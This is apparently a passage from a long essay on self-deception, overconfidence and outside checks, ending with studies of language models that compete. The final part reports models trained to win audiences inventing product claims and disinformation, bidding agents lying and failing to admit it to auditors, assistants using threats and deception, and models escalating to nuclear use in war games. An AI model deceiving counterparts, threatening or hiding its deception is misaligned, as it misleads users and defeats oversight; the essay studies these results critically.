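A doctor who could tell good warnings from misleading ones would do better than either. If she kept 24 of the 30 right answers and only 14 of the 70 wrong ones, she would score 10. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks people can't normally do this, because they would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to notice. Agolli argues that some AI agents might be able to.

All three views give the doctor good reason to repeat the calculation before giving the drug, though they disagree more about what she should believe. This disagreement matters more when she can't check the calculation, or when the warning comes from someone who wants her to doubt herself. A rival who tells every doctor that her calculations are unreliable, whether or not they are, gives none of them any evidence. An adversary will issue such warnings if they are enough to make people drop a belief.

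### Which limits an outside check removes

Löb's, Dawid's and Oakes's results are theorems, and so is Belot's claim about how many sequences defeat a learner. No discovery about human psychology could overturn them, but they apply only to reasoners who meet their conditions. Philosophers still disagree about whether Belot's result shows that anyone is arrogant, and about whether the doctor should drop her belief.

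No human being could meet Dawid's conditions. Kadane points out that the forecaster must never forget anything relevant and must have decided in advance how he would respond to every possible observation, including scientific discoveries that nobody has made yet. A real forecaster whose figures are too low on 80 days out of 100 can therefore admit his mistake without losing coherence, because he was never coherent in this sense. Belot's learners are idealised in the same way, and their failure is also judged over an infinite period.

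Another person can help even an ideal forecaster, because she need not share his starting assumptions. Suppose she expects the temperature to exceed his figure 80 per cent of the time if he is biased and half the time if he is not, and initially thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that he is biased. After those 100 days, she should be more than 99.99 per cent sure that he is. She can't be certain that her own assumptions are right either, but she can detect this bias.

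An outside check helps less against an opponent like Oakes's. It can reveal that the forecasts are wrong, but the opponent adapts to each correction, so the checking has to continue. Using a stronger system to check a weaker one only shifts Löb's limit to the stronger system, which can prove that the weaker one is consistent but can't prove the same about itself. Anyone who doubted the weaker system has at least as much reason to doubt the stronger. An outside check can't solve Alston's problem for perception as a whole, because reading the result of any check requires perception.

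Narrower doubts are much easier to settle. Roxanne can use a dipstick, and the doctor can ask a colleague, preferably a rested one, to repeat the calculation.

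## How well people judge themselves, and what helps

Unlike the tired doctor, people who misjudge themselves usually get no warning that their judgement might be poor. Psychologists and economists have measured how wrong people are about themselves, particularly when trying to win, and have tested several ways to correct these errors.

### Coming to believe one's own side

International debating competitions randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) used this to test whether people come to believe what they have to argue. They surveyed 473 debaters at four tournaments. In each round, debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, answered a survey, debated for an hour and answered another survey.

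Debaters could win money for accurate answers. Some questions were about facts. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the EU, debaters estimated how likely it was that more than 35 per cent of British respondents in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone. Anyone arguing for the motion would want this to be true. Debaters also estimated the chance that their side would win in the other rooms, where different teams debated the same motion, so their opinion of their own talent didn't matter.

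Before anyone spoke, the two sides already differed by about 7 percentage points on the facts and 6 on the chances of winning. Hearing an hour of opposing arguments made little difference. Afterward, the gap on the facts was 5 points and the gap on winning was 8, though the researchers measured the gap on winning again only at the two online tournaments. Neither change was statistically significant. Debaters had been listening, because they could list more arguments for the other side than before. The next day, the gap on the facts was still about four fifths as large.

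These effects are modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation each, and the third measure, donations to charities connected with the motion, showed no clear effect before the debate. Averaged over all three measures, the effects were about a fifth as large as those in earlier laboratory studies. But they were hard to remove. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect, even though bias cost debaters about 2 euros on average at the higher prize. More experienced debaters had a smaller gap on the facts (4 points instead of 10) but the same gap on winning. The competition's judges, who had no side to defend, predicted the bias quite well, so debaters have this bias even though their community knows about it.

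The same bias can prevent a settlement in a legal dispute. In 1995 Linda Babcock and colleagues gave 94 pairs of people the file of a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One person in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and they tried to agree on a payment. Among pairs who knew their roles before they read the file, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of those who learned their roles afterwards. Players who knew their roles from the start also disagreed more about what a judge would award. A 2019 replication found effects on such judgements about half as large, in people who had held their roles for less than an hour.

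Professional experience doesn't seem to correct overconfidence. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American lawyers to name a minimum goal for a case set for trial and estimate their chance of achieving it. The lawyers were overconfident on the whole, and those with more years of practice were no better calibrated.

### Whether self-deception helps to deceive others

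The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. A liar may hesitate, fidget or contradict himself, but someone who believes what he is saying has nothing to hide. If Trivers is right, people should become more confident when they stand to gain by persuading others, and that confidence should make them more persuasive.

In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), Schwardmann and van der Weele tested both predictions. They gave 288 people an intelligence test and divided them into groups of four. They told half the participants that they could later earn 15 euros by convincing interviewers that they had done well. Everyone then privately estimated the chance that they had scored in the top two of their group. Half of them had, so the average estimate should have been 50 per cent. It was 57.8 per cent among those who knew nothing about the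 interviews and 62.0 per cent among those who had been told about them.

That difference was barely significant, and it is no longer significant without one participant, who gave himself a 5 per cent chance. But a follow-up with 400 people found a somewhat larger difference, 54.4 against 60.8 per cent. In a study of 600 people, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that participants overestimated their performance more when they expected to persuade others, though the effect was small. When they could find out how they had done, they looked for information in ways more likely to bring good news.

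Schwardmann and van der Weele tested whether confidence persuades by giving the candidates feedback that was right only three times in four, so some people became more confident than others with the same results by luck. Each candidate then told an interviewer, in a single sentence, how likely they were to have come in the top two. When the feedback raised a candidate's private confidence by 10 points, interviewers rated that candidate about 3 points higher. Only about half of this increase came from the number the candidate stated.

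In the signal-jamming models, the manager knows how much he has inflated his profits. His exaggeration misleads only himself if he comes to believe his own figures while investors keep discounting them.

Trivers's theory faces several objections. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, thinks self-deception may be a by-product of arguing. Someone who prepares a case looks mainly for points in its favour, then forgets how one-sided the search was. The debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and this imbalance accounted for 44 per cent of the bias about winning, but only 14 per cent of the bias about facts. Schwardmann and colleagues say they can't tell from their results which account is right. Debaters who happened to believe in their side scored slightly higher, but the evidence for this was weak.

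In experiments, people also usually detect lies only slightly better than chance, so a liar would seem to gain little by fooling himself. Trivers's supporters can reply that spouses and employers have more time and practice than strangers in a laboratory. But spouses and employers also have more chances to find out the truth, and the good impression a job candidate makes in ten seconds may not last a year.

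Overconfidence may also help people in ways unrelated to deception. *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance* (Meer and Van Wesep, 2007) compared American college debaters' predictions of winning with their results. Experienced debaters were still overconfident, but their predictions were more accurate. This could happen if, for example, a novice's errors ranged from 10 points too low to 30 too high, while a veteran was always about 10 points too high. Meer and Van Wesep take the result as support for the idea that confidence improves performance, which would make some overconfidence worth having. But the result is also consistent with Trivers's theory, in which confidence helps by persuading the judges.

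Some measured overconfidence may reflect people's motives rather than their beliefs. Schwardmann and van der Weele measured confidence by letting people choose between betting on their own test result and entering a lottery with known odds. Someone who prefers his own result to a 60 per cent lottery seems more than 60 per cent confident, but he may just like betting on himself. Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli, in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, estimate that such motives account for at least 68 per cent of what researchers would normally measure as overconfidence. These motives could explain much of why both groups' estimates were above 50 per cent, but they are less likely to explain the difference between the groups, since both made the same kind of bet.

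### Seeing bias in other people

In 2002 Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described several common biases to people and asked how much they and the average American showed each one. Participants thought they were less biased than average, which the researchers called the *bias blind spot*. In another of their studies, people rated themselves on various qualities and then read that people tend to overrate themselves. Most of those who had rated themselves above average still thought their ratings were accurate or even too modest.

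*Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the original experiments with 969 people. Participants rated themselves less biased than others by a full standard deviation, which is a large effect for psychology. They also rated themselves as having fewer ordinary shortcomings than others, by about a third of a standard deviation, which the original study had not found. General self-flattery may therefore explain part of the bias blind spot, but probably not most of it. *Developing the Bias Blind Spot* (Elashi and Mills, 2015) found the same blind spot in children as young as seven.

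Pronin's explanation is that people use different evidence to judge other people's bias and their own, much as people in the finger-pressing experiment compared a force they felt with one they produced. A manager judges whether a colleague is biased by his behaviour, such as always hiring graduates of his own college. To judge herself, she looks for a biased motive in her own thoughts and doesn't find one. But most biases work without anyone noticing them, so finding none is very weak evidence that she is unbiased, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. When Pronin and Matthew Kugler had people read about how much of their thinking is unconscious, the blind spot went away, at least during the experiment.

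Researchers still disagree about what causes the bias blind spot. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) compared three explanations and found most support for the one that attributes the effect largely to how people interpret the experimenters' questions. A related finding also depends on how researchers ask. People rate their own decisions as less predictable than other people's, but *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others* reports that this difference was weak or absent when participants compared themselves with others directly. Someone trying to outguess an adversary might do well to compare their own predictability directly with other people's.

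Intelligence doesn't protect people from the bias blind spot. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, found that the blind spot was, if anything, slightly larger in people with higher cognitive ability, and that people without it were no better at avoiding the biases themselves. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* points out that West and colleagues say most biases get weaker as ability rises, although the New Yorker article took their study to mean that clever people are more biased. *Myside bias*, the tendency to evaluate evidence in favour of what one already believes, is an exception that matters a great deal in conflicts. Stanovich et al. (2013) report that it has very little relation to intelligence.

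In 1996, Ross and Andrew Ward described a more general habit, *naive realism*. People think they see the world as it is, so they expect any reasonable person with the same information to agree with them. When someone doesn't, they conclude that the person is ignorant, irrational or biased. In an earlier experiment by Ross and others, supporters of Israel and supporters of the Arab side watched the same television reports about the 1982 massacre of Palestinian refugees in Beirut. Each group thought the reports favoured the other. Naive realism could start a spiral even when nobody is deceiving anyone, because each side would take the other's honest disagreement as a sign of bad faith.

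### Overrating one's own knowledge and skill

Many people think they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked 16 graduate students to rate how well they understood various devices, write step-by-step explanations of some of them, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower, as they were in further studies with other groups. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was much weaker for facts such as the capitals of countries, perhaps because people can easily tell whether they can name a capital.

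A 2013 study by Philip Fernbach and colleagues suggested that explaining how a policy would work made people's political views less extreme. In later replications, people became less sure they understood the policy, but their views stayed as extreme as before.

The *Dunning–Kruger effect* is the claim that unskilled people lack the knowledge they would need to see that they are unskilled. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students on humour, grammar and logic. On average, those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile but thought they were at the 62nd. The best students slightly underestimated themselves.

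A graph like this doesn't require the unskilled to have any special problem. Suppose everyone's estimate of their own percentile follows the same rule:

estimate = 65 + 0.2 × (true percentile − 50).

If everyone starts by assuming they are at the 65th percentile and adjusts slightly for what they know about their own skill, the bottom quarter, whose true average is 12.5, will estimate 57.5, which is 45 points too high. The top quarter, whose true average is 87.5, will estimate 72.5, which is 15 points too low. Luck on the test exaggerates this pattern, because some people in the bottom quarter judged their ability correctly but scored badly by chance.

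*Estimating the relationship between skill and overconfidence* (Feld, Sauermann and de Grip, 2017) corrected for luck by using economics students' average grades as a second measure of skill. Weaker students were still more overconfident than stronger ones, but the relationship was considerably weaker than in estimates made with the usual method. *Unskilled and optimistic* found that competitive bridge players who knew quite accurately how they ranked still predicted better results than they got. Low performers therefore do overrate themselves, but not knowing their own skill is at most part of the reason.

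A paper quoted by Decision Science News argues that a majority of people can rate themselves above the median without being mistaken. Suppose half of all drivers are good and never crash, and 40 per cent of bad drivers crash in their first year. After a year, 80 drivers out of 100 have not crashed, and 50 of those are good. Each of the 80 can correctly put their chance of being in the better half at 62.5 per cent. The average over all 100 drivers is still 50 per cent, so the average estimates in the intelligence-test experiment are better evidence of overconfidence than a count of people who rate themselves above average would be.

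### Arguing against oneself

The easiest remedy is to think of reasons one might be wrong. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with opposite results. People usually find fault with the study that contradicts their view, and so become more extreme. Asking participants to be as fair as a judge or juror didn't help. But the bias disappeared when the researchers told them to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if its results had favoured the other side.

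Considering the opposite also helped in the motorcycle lawsuit. When Babcock and colleagues had players list the weaknesses of their own case before bargaining, the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35 to 4 per cent. Telling players about the bias helped much less. They expected their opponent to be biased but didn't correct for the bias in themselves, which is consistent with the blind spot.

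These were small laboratory studies, and the remedy worked less well with professionals. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked some of the lawyers in their study to give reasons they might not reach their goals, but this did not improve their calibration. A lawyer who has prepared a case for months has presumably already thought of an answer to each obvious weakness.

When people consider the opposite, they supply both the belief and the objections, so the exercise isn't an outside check. It can help them notice a double standard, or reasoning like that of Angleton's officers, who could count any story about Popov as a sign of a mole. But a deceiver will try to rely on objections that nobody involved has thought of, and the exercise can't supply those.

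### Keeping score

A forecast is an outside check on the forecaster's judgment if she doesn't control the outcome. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 90 per cent and is right 60 per cent of the time averages 0.33. She would average 0.24 if she said 60 per cent instead, while someone who always says 50 per cent averages 0.25. Overconfidence can therefore make a forecaster with some knowledge score worse than one with none.

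Experts who don't check how their predictions turn out can be badly calibrated for years. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from foreign-policy experts in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Those who were at least 80 per cent confident were right only 45 per cent of the time. Many of them said they had been almost right, or wrong only about the date.

Forecasters did far better in a geopolitical tournament that American intelligence agencies funded from 2011. Over three years their confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, and by 1 point among those who had both training and a team to work with. Scoring was only part of the reason. The participants were also volunteers who liked forecasting, and they answered clear questions that events soon settled. Skill at judging one's own accuracy may not transfer easily to other tasks. In laboratory competitions,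 people who got feedback after each round became less biased about their chances of winning, but they didn't apply the lesson to new kinds of contest.

Scoring predictions is not an outside check if the person who decides the outcome shares the forecaster's framework. To score Golitsyn's prediction that the KGB would send someone to discredit him, an officer had to decide whether the KGB had sent Nosenko, which was the question in dispute. A forecaster with something at stake can also choose easy questions, or word predictions so vaguely that almost any event would fulfil them.

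### Structured analysis and red teams

The CIA analyst Richards Heuer developed a method called *analysis of competing hypotheses*. An analyst lists every plausible explanation across the top of a table and every piece of evidence down the side, then marks which explanations each piece contradicts. The analyst sets aside evidence that fits every explanation, which would have included many of the anomalies in the Nosenko case, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

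Intelligence agencies taught Analysis of Competing Hypotheses for decades with little testing. In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared analysts who had just learned the method with colleagues who had not, 50 people in all. Those using it were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, and then averaging across analysts, worked much better, reducing the error by 61 per cent. One experiment on a single task can't settle whether the method works, but those who recommend it now need to show that it does.

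The table records the judgments of the person who fills it in, so it isn't an independent check on them. Angleton's officers would have marked even Nosenko's accurate reports as consistent with a plot. Averaging analysts' judgments has a similar limit, because it cancels only the errors they don't share.

A *red team* is a group whose job is to attack a plan or argue against a conclusion. It can be an outside check if its members really think differently. In experiments by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, groups thought of more original ideas when someone sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. Nobody seems to have measured how much red teams improve real decisions, and the best-known cases show how they fail.

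In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet power. The organisers had picked people who already thought the agency too complacent. The panel found no sign that the Soviet Union had deployed a new kind of submarine detector, but suggested it might have done so unnoticed. It also greatly overestimated how many bombers of a new type the Soviets would build. The debating results suggest a further risk, that people will come to believe a case simply because their job is to argue it.

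People who commission a red team may also have a stake in the result. In a large American war game in 2002, a retired Marine general, Paul Van Riper, commanded the enemy forces. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger to avoid electronic eavesdropping, and sank 16 American ships in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do, and he gave up his command in protest. Restarting was reasonable, since thousands of people still had training to do, but with the enemy's options restricted, an American victory was poor evidence that the American plans worked.

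### Agreeing on a test with an opponent

In an *adversarial collaboration*, researchers who disagree design a study together and say in advance what result would count against each side's view. A neutral colleague often acts as referee. Each side has a reason to look for flaws that the other would miss, and neither can easily explain away a result it has agreed to accept.

In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that people's everyday happiness stops rising with income at about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth found in 2021 that it keeps rising. In 2023 Kahneman and Killingsworth published a joint reanalysis of the data, with Barbara Mellers as referee. They found that happiness levels off only among roughly the least happy fifth of people. Kahneman's survey questions could detect misery but were poor at telling contented people from very happy ones, so he and Deaton had assumed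 that a pattern among unhappy people applied to everyone.

Few adversarial collaborations, in which opponents agree on how to test their rival views, settle the dispute. In one, supporters of two theories of consciousness agreed on a set of predictions, and independent laboratories tested them on 256 people. The results contradicted parts of both theories, but neither camp gave up. The test did little to calm the dispute. After the first results came out in 2023, more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling one of the theories pseudoscience. No one has compared this method with leaving the same opponents to work separately, so there is no good estimate of how often it changes minds.

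Two opponents can also share a mistaken assumption that neither thinks to test. The method requires both sides to want an answer more than they want to win, and a dishonest side has no reason to agree to a fair test.

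## What language models do when they compete

A language model is a program that learns from a vast amount of text how to reply to whatever a user gives it. Companies use these models to write advertisements, and some national security staffs have started using them to plan for crises. Researchers can also put a model through the same contest hundreds of times, which they can't do with a car dealer or a foreign minister.

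### Training a model to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether models become less honest when their training rewards only success with an audience. They used small versions of two freely available models, Qwen and Llama, and gave them three tasks: selling products, campaigning for election candidates and posting about the news. In the sales task, the model read a product description from Amazon and wrote two pitches. Twenty simulated customers, played by a third model, GPT-4o-mini, commented on the pitches and chose between them.

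In *rejection fine-tuning*, the simpler of the two training methods, the researchers discard the pitch that fewer customers chose and train the model to write pitches more like the winner. The other method, *text feedback*, also trains the model to predict the customers' comments. Neither method rewards falsehoods as such, but the customers see only the pitches, not the product description, so a pitch can win with an invented selling point and nothing penalises it.

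To measure honesty, El and Zou had another model, GPT-4o, compare each message with its source and flag anything misleading. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't say what the case was made of. After training with text feedback, the pitch praised its soft silicone, which the product description doesn't mention. In another, a trained model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78. The researchers also labelled 20 messages by hand for each of five kinds of fault. They agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of the 20 for four kinds, and on 16 for the fifth.

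El and Zou report in their summary that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. The sales figure is for Llama after rejection fine-tuning, when it won 56.3 per cent of its contests with the untrained version, where 50 per cent would be a tie. The deception figure is for Llama after text feedback, when the share of misleading pitches rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, or about three more pitches in a thousand. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and in two of the three checks it flagged 2.54 per cent of pitches for both the untrained and the trained model, so the rise could easily be noise.

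Other results are much clearer. The table shows what happened after text feedback.

| Fault | Model | Flagged before | Flagged after | Contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | Qwen | 0.9% | 1.3% | 50.5% |
| | Llama | 2.3% | 2.6% | 55.9% |
| Election disinformation | Qwen | 5.7% | 7.2% | 53.0% |
| | Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 54.9% |
| Social media disinformation | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.8% | 57.5% |
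| | Llama | 7.8% | 5.5% | 52.4% |

Qwen's false social media posts nearly tripled, and repeated checks gave almost the same figures. Llama's fell by more than a quarter, even though it also became more popular. The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and education instead of by life story, misleading sales pitches still became more common on average, but election disinformation did not.

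Training a model to win usually made it less truthful, even though it was instructed to stick to the truth, but the size of the effect varied widely. Real people also found the trained Llama persuasive, preferring its pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrication. Someone who buys the watch case, for example, can find out that it isn't silicone, return it and leave a bad review. The simulated customers started afresh with every pitch, so they never learned to discount exaggeration as the investors do in signal jamming.

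### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let models adapt without retraining them. Their *agents*, language models set to pursue a goal over several steps, bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile listing its real abilities, costs and deadlines. A client picked the winner from the bidders' public statements alone, and an auditor who could see the profiles counted the falsehoods. The agent then reviewed how the bidding had gone and rewrote its instructions.

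The rewriting helped the agents win. When their instructions didn't mention deception, Qwen's share of contracts rose from 8 to 44 per cent and GPT-5's from 6 to 48 per cent. The share of their turns containing deception also rose, from 52 to 68 per cent for Qwen and from 64 to 78 per cent for GPT-5. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges spontaneously as an "evolutionarily stable strategy".

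Even before any rewriting, though, the auditor found at least one falsehood in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions, depending on the model, so the agents had little need to discover lying. The claim about stability goes well beyond the experiment. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, a rare alternative can't do better. To test this, the researchers would have needed to introduce a few honest bidders into a population of liars and follow them over many rounds, but they let each agent revise its strategy only once, to isolate the immediate effect.

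Honesty also did better than suggested by the paper's subtitle, "When Agents Evolve, Deception Wins". When the researchers steered agents towards honest strategies, Gemini won every contract, though the auditor still found many false claims. The main evidence for deception's advantage is that deceptive strategies worked better in new situations. Across nine unfamiliar scenarios, Qwen won every contract with a deceptive strategy and two thirds with an honest one, a difference of about three contracts.

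GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor, which is a further problem. An agent that learns to please this client is learning what GPT-4o favours, and any kind of falsehood that GPT-4o tends to miss could win a contract and also go uncounted. The researchers found that GPT-4o's audits agreed closely with human judgements, which supports the count of falsehoods but doesn't show that human clients would have chosen the same winners.

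The researchers also compared the auditor's findings with the agents' own accounts of whether they had deceived anyone. Agents that had revised freely, or towards honesty, admitted every deception the auditor found. An agent that always confessed would do equally well on this measure, and it would seldom be wrong, because nearly every session contained a falsehood. Qwen and Gemini agents steered towards deception failed to admit about 30 per cent of theirs. Ying and colleagues see this as rationalisation and self-deception, but an agent told to mislead may simply have continued to do so.

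### Lies and threats between agents

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) told agents which tactics to use, so their study measures what agents can do rather than what they do unprompted. In one test, two AI assistants arranged a meeting for their users. When told to negotiate fairly, the first assistant got its preferred time in only 2.7 per cent of runs.

| Tactic | Got preferred time | No meeting arranged |
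|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 36% | 35% |
| Threats | 54% | 45% |
| Deception | 70% | 13% |

Persuasion and threats often failed because the other assistant offered a compromise and the first one held out for more. The runs with threats also had a lower turn limit, which may have caused some of the failures. Deception caused far fewer breakdowns, probably because an assistant that accepts a lie about someone's calendar treats conceding as reasonable. In separate tests where an agent sought a reviewer's approval, deception again worked best, and agents told to persuade without inventing anything still made false claims in 57 per cent of conversations.

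### Nuclear crises

The first well-known war game with language models was a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. As Elbaum and Panter (2025) recount in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, five models took turns playing all eight countries in a 14-day simulated crisis. Every day, each country chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from negotiations to nuclear attack. All the models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and none had de-escalated by the end. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human ratings, which developers use to make a model's answers more helpful and less harmful.

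*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and recorded much more of their reasoning. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

In each turn, both models assessed the situation and their own abilities, then forecast the other side's next move. Each then wrote a public signal of what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the signal. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number for his analysis, with all-out war at 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions. An action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that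 raised it by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was accidental.

Eight of the available actions were concessions of some kind, and no model chose any of them, even when losing badly. The most peaceful action that any model took was to return to its starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 moves at the nuclear level, which include threats and displays. They did so after 18 per cent of the moves that reached tactical nuclear use, meaning the use of smaller nuclear weapons on the battlefield.

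Payne reports that both sides made nuclear threats or displays in 95 per cent of games, and that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in also 95 per cent. The second figure may be too high, because it seems to include every action numbered 450 or more, and action 850 is only a threat of strategic attack.

Models reached all-out nuclear war only three times, and neither figure refers to it. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, a final warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and an accident turned it into all-out war. Payne reports accidents in 86 per cent of games. They were this common because the models made so many nuclear moves. If each nuclear move has a 10 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one accident in 20 moves is 88 per cent.

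### Reputation and deadlines

The three models handled their reputations differently. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. When the stakes were higher, it usually acted more aggressively than it had signalled, and its opponents didn't adjust. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time, so its opponents learned not to rely on them.

GPT-5.2 was generally restrained in games without a deadline, and it lost all four it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight. In one of these, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched its nuclear campaign on turn 19, just before time ran out. Gemini had forecast a conventional mobilisation for that turn, citing GPT-5.2's record of doing less than it threatened. The record was accurate, but it came from turns when GPT-5.2 still had time to wait.

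Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training on human ratings, which may reward peaceful-sounding answers, and that the prospect of certain defeat can override it. He can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training details. Whatever the cause, someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have thought it much safer than it was.

The evidence that deadlines had an effect is suggestive but limited. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games against other models, a split this uneven between games with and without deadlines would occur about 6 per cent of the time. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

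### Naming a risk and taking it anyway

Some models described their own weaknesses accurately but didn't correct them. In a game against its own copy, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and that its approach might make it overconfident. In the same turn, it threatened a strategic nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 wrote that its awareness of its situation was "not yet translating into strong corrective mechanisms" and carried on as before. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might hide a real strike, but it still forecast only another threat and lost the game that turn.

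The models could also recognise an escalation spiral. Claude once described one and de-escalated. In another game, it wrote that both sides were in an extremely dangerous spiral and then launched an expanded nuclear campaign, arguing that backing down would look weak to rivals around the world.

People do something similar. The players in the motorcycle lawsuit knew about a bias but didn't correct their own. Admitting to overconfidence in general is easy because it doesn't commit anyone to a different decision. To act on that admission, Claude would have had to change a particular estimate, such as the chance that its opponent would retaliate, and then choose again.

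These passages are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they seem. Payne calls some of the models' assessments unprompted, but every turn he instructed each model to assess how well it forecast, judged honesty and reasoned about its own reasoning. The models also reused wording from their briefings. Claude attributed its possible overconfidence to "my intellectual approach", and the briefing for one of the two leaders describes him as intellectual. Gemini described its style as "intuitive with bravado", the exact words the briefing uses for the other leader. A model with no insight into itself would probably be about as likely to write either sentence as a model with insight.

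### How much the rules explain

Under Payne's rules, the side that takes the more aggressive action each turn gains territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions. A large enough lead wins the game outright. Fighting weakens both sides' forces. The game resembles the dollar auction, in which both bidders pay but only the higher one gets the dollar. A model that made a concession while its opponent pressed on would lose territory, so it is less surprising that none did.

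Payne thinks the results support the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, who argued that the side more willing to escalate gains an advantage. But the rules of Payne's game give that side an advantage directly. They also count an all-out nuclear attack as mutual destruction only if both sides choose it in the same turn. A real government considering a nuclear attack would expect retaliation and would care about more than territory.

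But the rules can't explain why the models behaved so differently. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over an alliance, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats in the same scenario. Payne makes a similar point in reply to the objection that his Cold War briefings primed the models to behave like Cold War leaders. He says that if the briefings had determined the outcome, the models would have behaved alike.

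So the briefings did not decide everything, but they could still have made every model more aggressive than it would otherwise have been. Testing this would require games with different briefings and rules. Games with human players would also help, because Payne's games can't show whether people would have done any better under the same rules. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but the models' choices also changed with the details of the scenario.

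Payne's appendix is also unclear about how much deception the signals allowed. One passage says that neither side saw the other's signal until the following turn, when it could also see the action, but another describes the signals as a way to communicate within the turn. If the first is correct, a false signal couldn't mislead anyone about the move it accompanied, although it could affect the sender's reputation.

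### Asking the same question again

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, argue that a pattern of choices can be attributed to a model only if it persists through changes that shouldn't matter, such as repeating the question or reordering the options. They also note that earlier nuclear studies, including Payne's, used invented countries. They criticize the field as a whole, but their criticisms apply with some force to Payne, whose games included few or no repeats of the same pair of models in the same scenario.

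One study asked eight models for advice on 151 situations written by international relations experts. Of these, 76 were about whether to escalate. The researchers put real countries into each situation, sometimes added sentences to increase the pressure, and asked every version five times with the answer choices in random order. In the escalation scenarios, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 8 to 23 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Seven of the eight did so most often when advising North Korea.

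The same model often gave different advice when asked the same question again. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. Some of this variation is by design, because the researchers left the models' *temperature*, which controls how random their output is, fairly high. But the variation makes a single game or answer a poor guide to what a model will usually do.

These rates look far lower than Payne's, partly because the studies count different things. Jensen and colleagues count single answers, while Payne counts games in which something happened at least once, and his games averaged about 31 moves. If every move had an independent 10 per cent chance of being a nuclear attack, 96 per cent of such games would include one. The highest rate at which any model in the benchmark recommended actual nuclear use was 1.9 per cent, and the same rate per move would produce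 an attack in about 45 per cent of games. Repetition explains a good part of the gap, and the rules and the opponent's behaviour may explain much of the rest.

Small changes to a model's settings or instructions can also make it much less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera's war game with a small Mistral model, running each version ten times. They scored every action on a scale from −2, for moves such as opening peace talks, to 60, for nuclear escalation. At the usual temperature, countries averaged 6.4. Lowering the temperature almost to zero cut this to 3.3. Asking the model to write down de-escalation strategies before acting cut it to 2.8, and no country took nuclear action. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation made little difference.

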